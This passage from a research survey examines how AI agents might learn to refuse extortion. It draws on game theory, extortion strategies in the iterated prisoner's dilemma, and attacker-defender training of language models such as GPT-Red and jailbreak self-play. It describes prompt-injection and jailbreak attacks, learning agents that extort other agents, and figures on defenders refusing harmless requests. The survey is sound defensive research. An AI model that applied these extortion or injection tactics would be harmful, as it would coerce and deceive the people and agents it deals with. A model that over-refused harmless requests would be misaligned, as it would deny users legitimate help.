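| 2 | −1.96 | −0.60 | r = 0.39 |
| 5 | −2.00 | −0.03 | r = 0.48 |

Always refusing does better when k is above about 0.73. Below that, the threat-maker reacts too weakly for deterrence to outweigh the losses from refusing. At k = 0.5, it still threatens a committed refuser 38% of the time.

Whether the target learns to refuse depends on how often it refuses at the start. At k = 1, a target that begins by refusing half the time will move towards always refusing, while one that begins at 30% will return to always paying. A target trained only on ordinary per-episode reward would already pay almost every time, so developers would have to train it to refuse some threats before this stage, perhaps by having it imitate examples.

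They could instead score two whole policies, one that always pays and one that always refuses, and keep the better one. An evolutionary method would make this comparison only if its random changes were large. Starting from r = 0 at k = 1, a single change would have to raise r to about 0.80 before the new policy earned more than the old one.

Mixing several kinds of threat-maker makes the valley shallower. Threat-makers that would lose more by carrying out their threats give up at lower refusal rates, so a varied population drops out gradually as r rises. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the threat rate is 1 − r and the target's reward is the same as in the one-question rehearsal, where refusing benefits the target once r is above 1/6. But the leader's reward still changes in jumps when followers of different types each play an exact best response. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower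 Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) points this out and handles the jumps by dividing the leader's possible policies into regions within which every follower's response stays the same.

### Environments that react to the policy

The same difficulty arises whenever an agent's environment responds to its policy as well as its actions. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors et al., 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car. Suppose its makers choose at random each day whether it drives cautiously or aggressively, and other drivers can't tell which. Cautious driving would probably do better because it causes fewer accidents. But once such cars were common and everyone knew they were cautious, other drivers might cut them off. The paper cites reports that people already bully timid self-driving cars.

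"Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments" studies learners that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. If such a learner settles on a policy, and keeps trying every action often enough to value it accurately, the policy must be "ratifiable", meaning that every action it takes is the best available given how the environment reacts to that policy.

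The optimal policy may not pass this test. Their main example is a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory in which a predictor fills a box with money only if it expects you to leave a second box behind. In their version, taking both boxes always earns 5 more than taking one, whatever policy the predictor has foreseen, so the learner can settle only on taking both. Yet always taking both earns 5, while always taking one earns 10.

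Paying is like taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Against a threat-maker with a graded response, some threats arrive whatever the policy, and paying any one of them earns 3 more than refusing it. Always paying is therefore the only ratifiable policy, even at k = 5, where always refusing would earn almost 2 more. A learner that refuses can keep refusing if it never tries paying, because it then has no estimate that would lead it to switch. Developers could use this to preserve a policy of refusal, but the learner would not have found that policy itself.

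Bell and colleagues proved their results for learners that estimate action values, and left methods that adjust the policy directly for future work. They say a learner could avoid the problem in principle by predicting the reward of a whole policy instead of a single action, but that it remains to be seen whether this is practical. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, traces the underlying mistake to the common shortcut of treating other agents as part of the environment, which is correct only while those agents are not learning.

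*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022), from a separate line of research, draws a similar distinction between stable and optimal policies. A policy is stable if it is best for the environment it brings about, and optimal if it earns the most reward once the environment's reaction is counted. A stable policy can earn less than an optimal one. In the threat game, always paying is stable because paying is the target's best response to the threats that its paying attracts.

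In repeated retraining, developers deploy a policy, optimise against the resulting environment, and deploy again, aiming for a stable policy. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, say that all earlier work in the area had this aim. Their method compares the total reward of slightly different policies, each in the environment it produces, and moves towards the better one. They prove that it reaches an optimal policy if the environment reacts smoothly and a bonus for random behaviour is strong enough to outweigh that reaction.

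A threat-maker that plays an exact best response violates the smoothness condition. One that plays a graded response satisfies it, but a target that starts out always paying and changes its policy in small steps will still return to always paying unless the bonus is large. A large bonus would keep the target from refusing consistently.

*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) drops the smoothness assumption, partly because other agents' best responses can change abruptly. The paper guarantees a form of stability that holds for any environment. This does not help a refuser, because the stability test compares alternative policies in the environments that the current policy created. If the current policy is to give in to threats, a refuser would face all the threats that giving in had attracted and get no credit for the ones it would have prevented.

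Some evidence suggests that people respond to a committed policy. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) looked for behaviour that would punish the other side just enough, with as little loss to the punisher as possible. In an experiment with a virtual self-driving car, this policy discouraged human drivers from bullying the car. Bell and colleagues caution that people often don't play best responses, since they work from simplified ideas of how a car behaves and may not reason well about rare crashes. A target meant to deter human threat-makers might therefore need training partners that are less responsive to its policy than a best responder would be.

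### Giving in just rarely enough

A target doesn't have to refuse every threat to make threats unprofitable. One proposal, popular in online discussions of decision theory, is to give in at random, just rarely enough that the other side would have done better to behave fairly. In an ultimatum game over $10, a responder who considers an even split fair would accept an offer of $4 with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer keeps $6 if the responder accepts, so it gets slightly less than $5 on average. The responder still gets the $4 most of the time.

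In the threat game, this means paying slightly less than one third of the time. The threat-maker then loses money on average by making a threat, and if it makes one anyway, the target loses about 4 on average instead of the 5 it would lose by always refusing. The saving grows with the cost of carrying out the threat. If a refused threat cost the threat-maker 50 instead of 1, the target could pay about 96% of the time and still deter threats.

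To set this rate, the target has to know the threat-maker's payoffs, which the threat-maker has a reason to misrepresent. If the threat-maker can pass off a loss of 1 as a loss of 50, it can easily exploit a target that refuses only 4% of threats. A target that always refuses needs to know only that the threat-maker loses something when a threat is refused, which distinguishes threats from warnings.

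Refusing at just the right rate also works only against a threat-maker that reacts sharply and knows the rate precisely. With a graded response at k = 1, a target that refuses two thirds of the time averages −2.00, which is worse than always paying or always refusing. Even a threat-maker that plays an exact best response can misjudge whether to threaten if it has to estimate the rate. Suppose it asks ten questions and threatens if it gets fewer than seven refusals. It would threaten a target with a true refusal rate of 70% about 35% of the time, compared with about 1% for a target that refuses 90% of the time. The target would therefore have good reason in rehearsal to refuse at well above the minimum rate. Where threat-makers rely on a public record, as in Kreps and Wilson's model, even one payment can ruin the target's reputation.

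Partial refusal has its clearest advantage when some threat-makers can't be deterred. If 10% always threaten and the rest play an exact best response, the target averages −2 by always paying, −0.5 by always refusing, and −0.4 by refusing just over two thirds of the time. Partial refusal is therefore 0.1 better per episode than always refusing, but if the refusal rate drops just below two thirds, the other 90% start threatening as well and the average falls to −4.

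## Extortion and cooperation among learning agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Leader–follower training lets developers decide which agent adapts to the other. This decision matters because research on the repeated prisoner's dilemma shows that an agent that adapts to a fixed opponent can end up giving that opponent most of the gains. When both agents adapt, the outcome depends partly on which other agents they train with.

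In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns more in any single round, whatever the other player does. Cooperating can earn a player more only when the game repeats and each player can respond to what the other did before.

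### Extortion strategies

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can impose an unfair split just by choosing the right probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the last round. Averaged over many rounds, this extortioner's strategy guarantees that

extortioner's score − 1 = χ × (co-player's score − 1).

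The 1 is the score for mutual defection, and χ, the extortion factor, is the extortioner's gain over that score divided by the co-player's. The equation holds whatever the co-player does, even if the co-player has a longer memory.

With χ = 3, one such strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after only the extortioner did, 7/26 after only the co-player did, and 0 after both defected. Three simple co-players would get the following results against it:

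| Co-player | Extortioner's average | Co-player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cooperates half the time at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |

The more the co-player cooperates, the higher it scores, so if it adjusts its strategy to raise its own score, it moves towards full cooperation. When the co-player always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in only 7 rounds out of 11 and averages 3.73 points per round, more than the 3 it would get if both always cooperated.

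Press and Dyson simulated a learner playing against an extortioner with χ = 5. The learner changed its strategy in small steps to raise its own score. In all ten runs they plotted, the extortioner reached its maximum score of 3.94, while the learner got 1.59. They had no proof that this always happens, but none of their many other runs got stuck before reaching that maximum.

As χ grows, the extortioner's best possible score approaches 13/3, but the co-player's approaches 1. The co-player then has no reason to cooperate, which limits how much an extortioner can demand.

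A co-player that understands that the extortioner might change its strategy can instead refuse to cooperate, hurting both players, in the hope of a better split later. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game. If the extortioner has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", as they put it, resistance achieves nothing.

### Extortion without an announcement

An extortioner in the prisoner's dilemma never states a demand, so the co-player has to learn from its scores what it must do. Punishing the co-player also doesn't lower the extortioner's score in that round, because defecting always scores higher than cooperating within a round. Schelling defines a threat as something the threat-maker would prefer not to carry out, so a single act of punishment here does not meet his definition.

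The victim's result also differs from that in the threat game. A co-player that gives in to the χ = 3 extortioner gets 1.91, more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection. The extortioner is therefore making an unfair offer when compared with mutual defection, and its behavior looks like a threat only when compared with mutual cooperation. In the threat game, a target that pays gets −2 and would have been better off if the threat-maker had left it alone.

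Paul Christiano's essay "Implicit extortion" describes a strategy that combines features of both, because the manipulator states no demand but accepts a loss to itself in order to harm the learner.

| | States a demand | Punishing costs the extortioner at the time | Giving in is worse than being left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced threat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Implicit extortion | No | Yes | Yes |
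| Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma | No | No | No, if being left alone means mutual defection |

An unannounced threat has the same payoffs as an announced one, but it would get past a target that had learned to recognise threats by their wording and refuse them. To detect it, the target would have to notice that harm keeps following when it doesn't pay, which is harder when it has many unrelated reasons for not paying.

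A player who manipulates a learner's rewards could teach it to do more than give in to extortion. Press and Dyson also found strategies that fix the co-player's average score at any chosen value from 1 to 3, regardless of how the co-player plays. A player could switch slowly among these strategies to reward the co-player for some arbitrary feature of its last 1,000 moves. A learner that adapts to its score would then develop that feature in its play.

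### Unbending strategies

The extortioner may also be trying to raise its own score. Chen and Fu (2022), in *Outlearning Extortioners by Fair-minded Unbending Strategies*, looked for fixed strategies that take advantage of this. They call a strategy "unbending" if the extortioner's score against it falls whenever χ rises and neither player's score depends on φ, which sets how far the extortioner departs from repeating its last move. The extortioner then does best by bringing χ as close to 1 as it can, where 1 means an equal split.

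One class of unbending strategies is easy to check by hand. Suppose a player always cooperates after mutual cooperation. It cooperates with probability 0.3 if only it cooperated last time, 0.8 if only it defected, and 0.2 if both defected. These probabilities guarantee that

its own score − 3 = 2 × (opponent's score − 3).

When a player faces an extortioner, both players' equations must hold, so solving them together gives the two scores. Each cell below lists the extortioner's score first.

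| Extortion factor χ | Against a player that always cooperates | Against the unbending player |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00, 3.00 | 3.00, 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.50, 2.25 | 2.33, 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73, 1.91 | 2.20, 1.40 |
| 5 | 3.94, 1.59 | 2.11, 1.22 |

An extortioner that raises χ scores higher against a player that always cooperates but lower against an unbending player. The unbending player also loses by refusing, since at χ = 3 it gets 1.40, whereas it would get 1.91 by giving in. Refusing is worthwhile only if the extortioner eventually lowers χ. If neither player adapts, the unbending player keeps losing, as does a target that refuses a threat-maker whose policy is fixed.

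Chen and Fu found four classes of unbending strategy. One class exists only in games where one-sided cooperation gives the players a smaller combined payoff than mutual defection. There, both players' scores can fall below the score for mutual defection, and the extortioner's shortfall is then χ times the co-player's. These games are closer to the threat game, where a refused threat leaves both sides worse off than if they had never met, although in the threat game the target loses more than the threatener.

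*Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (Chen and Fu, 2023) allows an unbending player's opponent a wider range of strategies than extortion. The opponent chooses how often to cooperate after the unbending player cooperates and how often after that player defects. They play a donation game, in which a player who cooperates loses c and the other gains b. An unbending player can make it most profitable for the opponent to return every act of cooperation.

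The opponent may still fail to learn this. In one of their examples, b = 3, c = 1, and the opponent never cooperates after a defection. If it reciprocates less than 20% of acts of cooperation, it gains by reciprocating even less. The target had the same problem with graded threat-makers.

Experiments with people give mixed results. Chen and Fu cite one in which human players cooperated much less with a computer extortioner, which limited its gains. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2015) reports a longer experiment in which an extortionate computer player outscored a generous one. People cooperated more with both over time, apparently because they had learned that cooperating earned them more. Some resistance to extortion may therefore fade with experience.

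Extortion tends to do badly in a single evolving population. Two fixed extortioners hold each other to a score of 1, so extortion works less well as it spreads. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) concludes that strategies of this type evolve into less coercive ones. In *From extortion to generosity* (2013), evolving populations spent a disproportionate amount of time near generous strategies. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) reports that adding unbending players made cooperation more resilient in simulated populations that included extortioners.

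These results may give little reassurance about how targets would fare in a league. According to *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012), extortion does much better when the two players come from separate populations, such as a host species and the microbes living inside it. Threat-makers and targets in a league would also form separate populations, so threat-makers would never have to face each other.

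### Learning-aware training

Learning agents can discover extortion on their own if their training episodes are long enough. An ordinary, or "naive", learner treats its opponents as a fixed part of the environment and adjusts its policy after each batch of episodes. A learning-aware agent trains on longer episodes, each made up of many of the naive learner's episodes, so its training captures how its actions change the naive learner's later behaviour.

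Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, derived an update rule for such agents, called COALA-PG. A naive learner usually plays a batch of B games in parallel and averages over them before it updates. One action in one game shifts the learner's policy only slightly, by an amount proportional to 1/B, but the shift then affects all B games. The rule for changing the learning-aware agent's policy π accounts for both effects:

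∇J = E[ Σ ∇log π(a | h) × (R_now + R_later) / B ].

J is the agent's expected reward over the whole span, and ∇J is the direction of change that increases it fastest. E is the average over possible runs. The sum covers every action a in every game, and h is the history the agent had seen when it acted. ∇log π(a | h) is the change that would make that action more likely. R_now is the reward from the rest of the current episode in the same game. R_later is the reward from all later episodes, added up across all B games.

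The agent makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed, and it credits the action with later rewards in every game that the naive learner's update could have affected.

Suppose a target trained this way faces a naive threat-maker. If the target refused in every game of a batch, the threat-maker would lower its threat rate by ε, so one refusal lowers it by about ε/B. Assume the change lasts for K further episodes. A refusal costs the target 3 more than paying now, and later saves it a total of Kε(2 + 3r) across the B games, where r is its refusal rate. The update favours refusing when

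Kε(2 + 3r) > 3.

With ε = 0.1 and K = 20, the saving is at least 4, so even a target that has almost never refused would learn to refuse more. But ε may be much smaller at the start, because a threat-maker that already threatens nearly every time has usually settled on that choice, and a few refusals hardly change its policy. This example is an illustration, since Meulemans and colleagues did not study threats.

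#### Earlier methods

M-FOS, an earlier learning-aware method, doesn't divide R_now by B, so it gives the current episode B times as much weight relative to later ones. In the threat example with 16 parallel games, the later saving would have to exceed 48 instead of 3. M-FOS had produced cooperation in earlier tests, where the policies were simple tables and the expected rewards could be calculated exactly. But when Meulemans and colleagues trained a sequence model with the M-FOS update, the whole group ended up defecting.

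LOLA, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness", dates from 2018 and works by looking ahead. If θ stands for an agent's own parameters and θ′ for the co-player's, the agent tries to increase

J(θ, θ′ + Δθ′),

where Δθ′ is the change it expects the co-player to make in one or more learning steps. It also takes into account how its own parameters affect that change. This requires access to the co-player's parameters and some expensive calculus, both of which COALA-PG avoids.

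LOLA agents learned to cooperate with each other when they looked only a few steps ahead. When they looked many steps ahead, they tried to extort each other and both got low rewards. Meulemans and colleagues checked this by freezing a policy that had trained with 20 steps of look-ahead and training a new naive learner against it, and the policy extorted the learner. Adding the ordinary gradient, which treats the co-player as it currently is, improved the results of long look-ahead.

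#### From extortion to cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. They reported three main findings, first with exact calculations and then with sequence models.

Learning-aware agents extorted naive learners, even when they began by always defecting. When two agents that had learned extortion played each other and both kept learning, both cooperated more, because each one's strategy rewarded the other for cooperating more. Two extortioners with fixed strategies would have remained at mutual defection.

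The third finding was that groups mixing naive and learning-aware agents reached cooperation, while groups made up only of learning-aware agents stayed at defection. Meulemans and colleagues explain that a learning-aware agent updates only at the end of its long episode, so in a group of only such agents, none observes another learning or gets evidence that its behaviour could change what others do. Playing against naive learners provides that evidence and moves learning-aware agents from defection to extortion. Playing against each other then moves them from extortion to cooperation.

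The experiments also included CleanUp-lite, a two-player game on a small grid. Apples grow faster when the river is clean, but an agent that spends its time cleaning picks fewer of them. Either agent can "zap" the other, freezing it for five steps. COALA-PG agents got naive learners to do more of the cleaning and to zap less. The exploited naive learners still earned more than they did against agents trained with other methods. When learning-aware agents trained with both naive learners and each other, they zapped less and shared the cleaning more evenly.

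Zapping is the closest thing in these experiments to a threat that disadvantages the agent carrying it out, because it uses up a turn. But an agent can't announce a zap in advance or commit itself to zapping.

### Mixed-pool training

Separating naive learners from learning-aware ones may be unnecessary. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a single agent that plays both roles. It adapts to its opponent within an episode, using what it has seen so far, while training slowly changes its parameters across episodes. Several of the researchers also worked on the COALA-PG paper.

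Each learning agent spent half its episodes playing another learning agent and half playing a random fixed policy. Each fixed policy had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round, all drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. An episode lasted 100 rounds. The agents weren't told which kind of opponent they faced and had to infer it from the moves. The payoffs were the same as in the COALA-PG experiments.

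Weis and colleagues trained agents with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and with predictive policy improvement (PPI). PPI trained a network to predict the game, used it to simulate up to 15 rounds ahead, and favoured actions that did well in the simulations. Both methods produced agents that cooperated with each other in an experiment repeated with ten random seeds.

They then tested each step of their explanation separately:

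1. They trained a PPI agent against random fixed policies alone. When it later met particular fixed opponents, it identified what each was doing and moved to a best response within the episode.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by playing in ways that led the frozen agent to adapt towards cooperating on unfair terms.
3. They took two agents that had learned extortion in this way and trained them against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more within the episode, and further training strengthened this until both cooperated.

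In the full experiment, the fixed policies keep each agent adaptable and therefore open to extortion. The other learners take advantage of this, and their pressure on one another leads to cooperation. Partway through training, agents tried to extort each other early in an episode and cooperated more later on. They learned to cooperate with opponents that respond in kind. They mostly defected against fixed policies that didn't behave like tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move, and exploited many of them.

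Two changes to the setup led to mutual defection. In one, Weis and colleagues told each agent at the start of every episode whom it faced. If the opponent was a fixed policy, the agent saw its exact probabilities, and if the opponent was another learner, the agent saw a simple marker. The agent then doesn't need to infer its opponent's strategy from the moves, so it has less reason to learn to adapt, and its opponent has less to exploit.

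In the other, they removed the fixed policies, so the agents trained only against another learner. For PPI, this also meant replacing the initial training data, from 200,000 games between random fixed policies, with random moves. The PPI agents' collapse may therefore reflect either change or both, but the A2C agents, which had no such initial training, also collapsed.

The explanation fits PPI better than A2C. In the second step, the A2C exploiter earned about 1.25 per round against the frozen A2C agent, more than the 1 available from mutual cooperation. The PPI exploiter earned about 0.9 against its frozen opponent. Weis and colleagues took the A2C exploiter's irregular play as a sign that it had found a complicated trick rather than a regular form of extortion. In the third step, pairs of A2C agents first moved towards cooperation, but some later fell back to defection, depending on the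 random seed.

### Adaptable targets in the threat game

The experiment suggests that a varied population in a threat league would teach the target to adapt within an episode, which could make it easier to extort. In the five-round threat game, an adaptable target could refuse the first threat and then pay if the threats continued. It would lose 5 to a selective threat-maker and 13 to an indiscriminate one, while a target that always pays loses 10 to either. Adapting therefore does better than always paying if more than three eighths of the threat-makers are selective. Refusing every time does better than always paying only if more than three quarters are selective, so a varied population would favour adapting at a much lower selective share than it would favour consistent refusal.

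A new threat-maker trained against a frozen copy of the adaptable target would then learn to persist, because the later payments outweigh the loss from the first refusal. Once persistent threat-makers make up more than five eighths of the population, the target does better by paying from the start. This would repeat the first two steps of the Weis experiment, and training could stop there with the target paying.

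The third step requires a target that can change the threat-maker's behaviour. The threat-maker would therefore have to adapt during the episode, and the episode would have to be long enough for the target to benefit. In a 100-round episode, a target that always pays loses 200. Refusing every threat is better if the threat-maker gives up after 39 or fewer refusals. Whether it gives up depends on which side adapts first, and a target that has learned to adapt quickly is at a disadvantage.

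When Weis and colleagues identified the opponents, an agent could learn from the marker only that it faced a learner. From a record, a threat-maker could also learn how that learner had answered threats, which is the information that made deterrence possible in the chain-store models. So the collapse that followed identification doesn't mean that records of refusal would do harm.

The prisoner's dilemma cannot show whether an agent would refuse a costly committed threat, because it contains none. Without special training, short-sighted learners defect in the prisoner's dilemma, which amounts to refusing to give the other player anything, but they give in when threatened in the threat game. The experiments therefore show how to get agents to stop refusing each other, whereas a target of threats needs to learn to refuse.

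Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also creates a gain for both players to share, so two extortioners can both benefit from ending their conflict on equal terms. In the threat game, the players' payoffs sum to zero whether the target pays or the threat-maker leaves it alone. A threat-maker whose target pays would lose 2 by stopping, so pressure from both sides need not end the threats.

Developers could create a shared gain by letting every agent both make and receive threats, and adding a small cost to each payment. Suppose that agents always pay 2 when threatened, and that each payment costs the payer an extra 0.1. If two agents threaten each other, each gets −0.1, and if neither does, each gets 0. If only one makes a threat, it gets 2 and the other gets −2.1. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma in which making a threat is defection. Mixed-pool training might then teach the agents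 to stop threatening each other, but they would not have learned to refuse threats from an agent that can't be threatened itself.

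## Attacker and defender populations for language models

The agents in the prisoner's dilemma experiments had only a few possible moves. An AI system that needs to withstand extortion is more likely to be a language model that reads messages and acts on them. Several groups have trained language models against other models that attack them, sometimes whole populations of them, so exploiter training carries over to language. In all of this work, though, the designers reward the defender for resisting, and resisting does not hurt its performance on its own task.

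### GPT-Red

*GPT-Red* describes an attacker of the same name, which OpenAI trained mainly to find prompt injections. A prompt injection is text that tries to make a model follow instructions it should ignore, for example by hiding them in a web page or email that the model reads while working for someone else. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The training program picks a task, a defender and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the defender to leak private data.
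2. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender, sees how it responds, and submits a final attack.
3. Automatic checks test whether the attack stays within the rules, which usually let the attacker change only one tool result or a few unimportant files. An attack that breaks the rules earns 0.
4. The defender carries on with its task with the attack in place.
5. Both models receive their rewards and update.

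The attacker earns a reward when a valid attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the original task. These rewards are often not exact opposites, since a defender can resist an attack and still do the original task badly.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red starting from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time. The training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of the company's recent production models, and OpenAI calls it the largest published safety training run.

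OpenAI measured all the results itself. In early experiments with a single defender, attackers often settled on one narrow kind of attack. Adding defenders with different strengths gave the attacker a reason to look for each one's weaknesses. In one test, OpenAI trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks that had worked on one defender against the other eight. These attacks did not always work, which suggests that the attacker had learned to study its opponent and adapt. A selective threat-maker would need the same skill to work out which targets are worth threatening.

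OpenAI also compared defenders trained against three kinds of attacker. Two were frozen models prompted to attack, and one of these could test its drafts on the defender. The third kept learning throughout. Defenders that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. However, the frozen attackers had never been trained to attack, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of an opponent that keeps adapting from the benefit of a more skilled one.

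The robustness of GPT-5.6, the production model that OpenAI trained with GPT-Red's help, depended heavily on the kind of attack. OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-Red* reports that the model failed against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the conversation itself. In tests that OpenAI held back from the model's training, which included GPT-Red's strongest attacks and the entire area of agentic coding, it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.

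According to the announcement, GPT-5.6 trained on attacks that GPT-Red generated after GPT-Red's own training had finished. This can work for prompt injections because the right response is to resist, whatever the attacker does next. But training against a threat-maker that no longer learns would teach the target to give in to threats.

### Keeping attackers varied

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also measured how attackers lose variety. They studied jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get a model to give harmful help. When they trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. With Self-RedTeam, their self-play method in which one model plays both attacker and defender, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks.

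Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TriPlay-RL*, trained an attacker, a defender and an evaluator in turn. The attacker faced several defenders and lost reward for repeating itself. They scored the variety of its attacks on a scale where higher means more varied:

| | Penalty for repetition | No penalty |
|---|---|---|
| All three models keep learning | 0.588 | 0.514 |
| Only the attacker learns | 0.156 | 0.004 |

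Letting the other models learn made far more difference than the penalty. Without either, the attacker succeeded 98.2% of the time against one weak model but less than 3% of the time against a stronger one. With both, it succeeded 85.4% of the time against the weak model and 6.6% against the stronger one.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, found that their attacker settled on a few ways of framing its requests even though the defender was learning too. They tried two techniques for keeping its word choices varied, which did not solve the problem. They suggest rewarding new strategies or training against a more varied pool of defenders. Their attacker faced only one defender during this joint training, whereas Tan and colleagues' attacker faced several, which may explain part of the difference.

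*Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes what may be the closest published system to a league of language models, built for computer security. Four attackers edit software, sometimes hiding a security flaw in it, and four defenders review the edits. All eight share one frozen base model, but each has its own small set of trainable parameters. Every 50 rounds, a tournament removes the weakest and replaces it with an altered copy of one survivor or a mixture of two. Both strength and variety count towards survival.

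Pahwa and colleagues also report that a defender's training reward keeps rising when the attacker stops improving, so they judge progress against an outside attacker and past opponents. A threat league could use the same test to tell whether the defender is deterring threats or the threat-makers have stopped learning.

Part of this system would work against refusal, however. It gives each agent credit by comparing its reward with the rewards of other agents that faced identical conditions:

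credit = own reward − average reward of the others.

This removes differences due to task difficulty or opponent strength. In the threat game, suppose the same frozen threat-maker threatens two targets. One pays and gets −2, and the other refuses and gets −5, so the payer's credit is +3 and the refuser's is −3. The comparison leaves out deterrence because it holds the threat fixed.

If each target instead faced a threat-maker that had already adapted to it, the payer would get −2 and the refuser 0. Their credits would be −2 and +2. A threat league could use the same formula, but each target would need its own copy of the threat-maker, adapted to it before scoring began.

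### One model or several, and refusing too much

Self-RedTeam saves memory by using one set of parameters for both attacker and defender. Tan and colleagues use separate models and regard sharing parameters as an open problem, because training a model to attack is likely to make it less safe, and training it to defend may weaken its attacks. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys so that its attacking skills don't reach the public. The same precaution would make sense for threats, since a shared model would learn extortion along with refusal.

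A defender also needs a reason not to refuse everything. In Self-RedTeam, half of the starting prompts are harmless, and the attacker gains if it can make the defender refuse one of them. The other systems have their own safeguards:

| | Models | Updates | Safeguard against refusing too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GPT-Red* | Separate attacker and defenders | Both sides each round | The defender must also complete its task |
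| Liu and colleagues | One shared model | Both roles together | The defender loses reward for refusing harmless prompts |
| Tan and colleagues | Three separate models | One at a time | Unsafe answers score −1, plain refusals 0 and safe help +1 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Separate attacker and defender | Alternating every 10 steps in the main ablation | The defender earns reward for helpful answers to harmless prompts |
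| Pahwa and colleagues | Four attackers and four defenders on one base | Alternating blocks | 30% of edits contain no flaw, and false alarms lose reward |

Without such safeguards, safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests. Liu and colleagues tested another safety method that made a Llama model much harder to attack but cut its compliance with harmless requests from 92.4% to 0.4%. The model they trained with Self-RedTeam complied 94.9% of the time.

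These figures can differ depending on who measures them. For another model, Liu and colleagues report 96.0% compliance after Self-RedTeam training. Bullwinkel and colleagues list 82.8% for the same method, base model and benchmark. They took that figure from the paper on a competing method. The two evaluations may have used different versions of Self-RedTeam.

A stronger attacker can also make the defender refuse more harmless requests. When Bullwinkel and colleagues doubled the size of the attacker, the success rate of one set of jailbreaks against the defender fell from 31.7% to 21.2%, but the defender's compliance with harmless prompts from the same benchmark also fell, from 95.6% to 88.8%. A threat league could have a similar problem if better threat-makers taught the target to refuse offers and lawful demands as well.

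### How threats differ from these attacks

A model that ignores a prompt injection can still finish its task and earn full reward. In the threat game, by contrast, a target that refuses a committed threat gets −5, while one that gives in gets −2.

The attackers' incentives also differ. In GPT-Red's training, every attacker must attack, and a failed attack earns no reward but brings no further penalty. The defender therefore cannot make attacks less frequent by resisting them. Deterrence is possible only if the attacker can leave the target alone and loses something when the target refuses.

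Liu and colleagues prove that in the zero-sum version of the Self-RedTeam game, a defender at equilibrium answers every prompt safely. They assume that a plain refusal scores 0 and an unsafe answer scores less, so a defender can guarantee itself 0 by refusing everything. If some prompt still produced an unsafe answer, the attacker could switch to it and push the defender below 0, so the original policies would not have been an equilibrium.

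In the threat game, the same reasoning favours paying, as AlphaStar's max-min weighting did, because no policy guarantees the target more than −2.

Who commits first also matters more in the threat game, because it decides whether the target pays. In a two-player zero-sum game, committing first gives no advantage if both sides can randomise. *MAGIC* (2026) trains the attacker and defender in turn, freezing one while the other trains. It treats the attacker as anticipating the defender's response, which makes the attacker the leader in leader–follower training.

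### Rewarding refusal directly

Developers could copy these systems' approach and reward the target for refusing threats. Any bonus b above 3 per refusal would be enough, since refusing leaves the target 3 worse off than paying.

Rewarding resistance would remove most of the obstacles from earlier sections. It works against both frozen and adaptive threat-makers, even when each episode contains only one threat. The target needs to refuse only sometimes at the start of training. Occasional threats during exploration would strengthen refusal instead of weakening it. GPT-Red's results also suggest that this approach can work at the scale of a production model.

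If the bonus b is above 5, though, a target could gain by provoking threats, because refusing one would give it more than the 0 it gets if left alone. A penalty of more than 3 for each payment avoids this problem, because a target that refuses still gets −5.

Either version needs a judge that can recognise threats. Suppose the judge labels a certain kind of demand as a threat with probability h. For a bonus or penalty of size b, refusing that kind of demand is worthwhile when

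b × h > 3.

With a bonus of 4, the judge must recognise more than 75% of real threats. A penalty of 10 lowers this to 30%, but the target would then also learn to refuse lawful fines with the same payoffs if the judge mislabelled more than 30% of them as threats. With a larger penalty, training can therefore tolerate more missed threats but fewer false alarms.

Judging threats may be harder than judging jailbreaks, because whether something is a threat depends on what would have happened without the demand. Even judging jailbreaks can be difficult. Tan and colleagues' evaluator had to distinguish between unsafe answers, plain refusals and safe help. After training, the 8-billion-parameter version was right 64.3% of the time, and the 14-billion-parameter version 98.2%.

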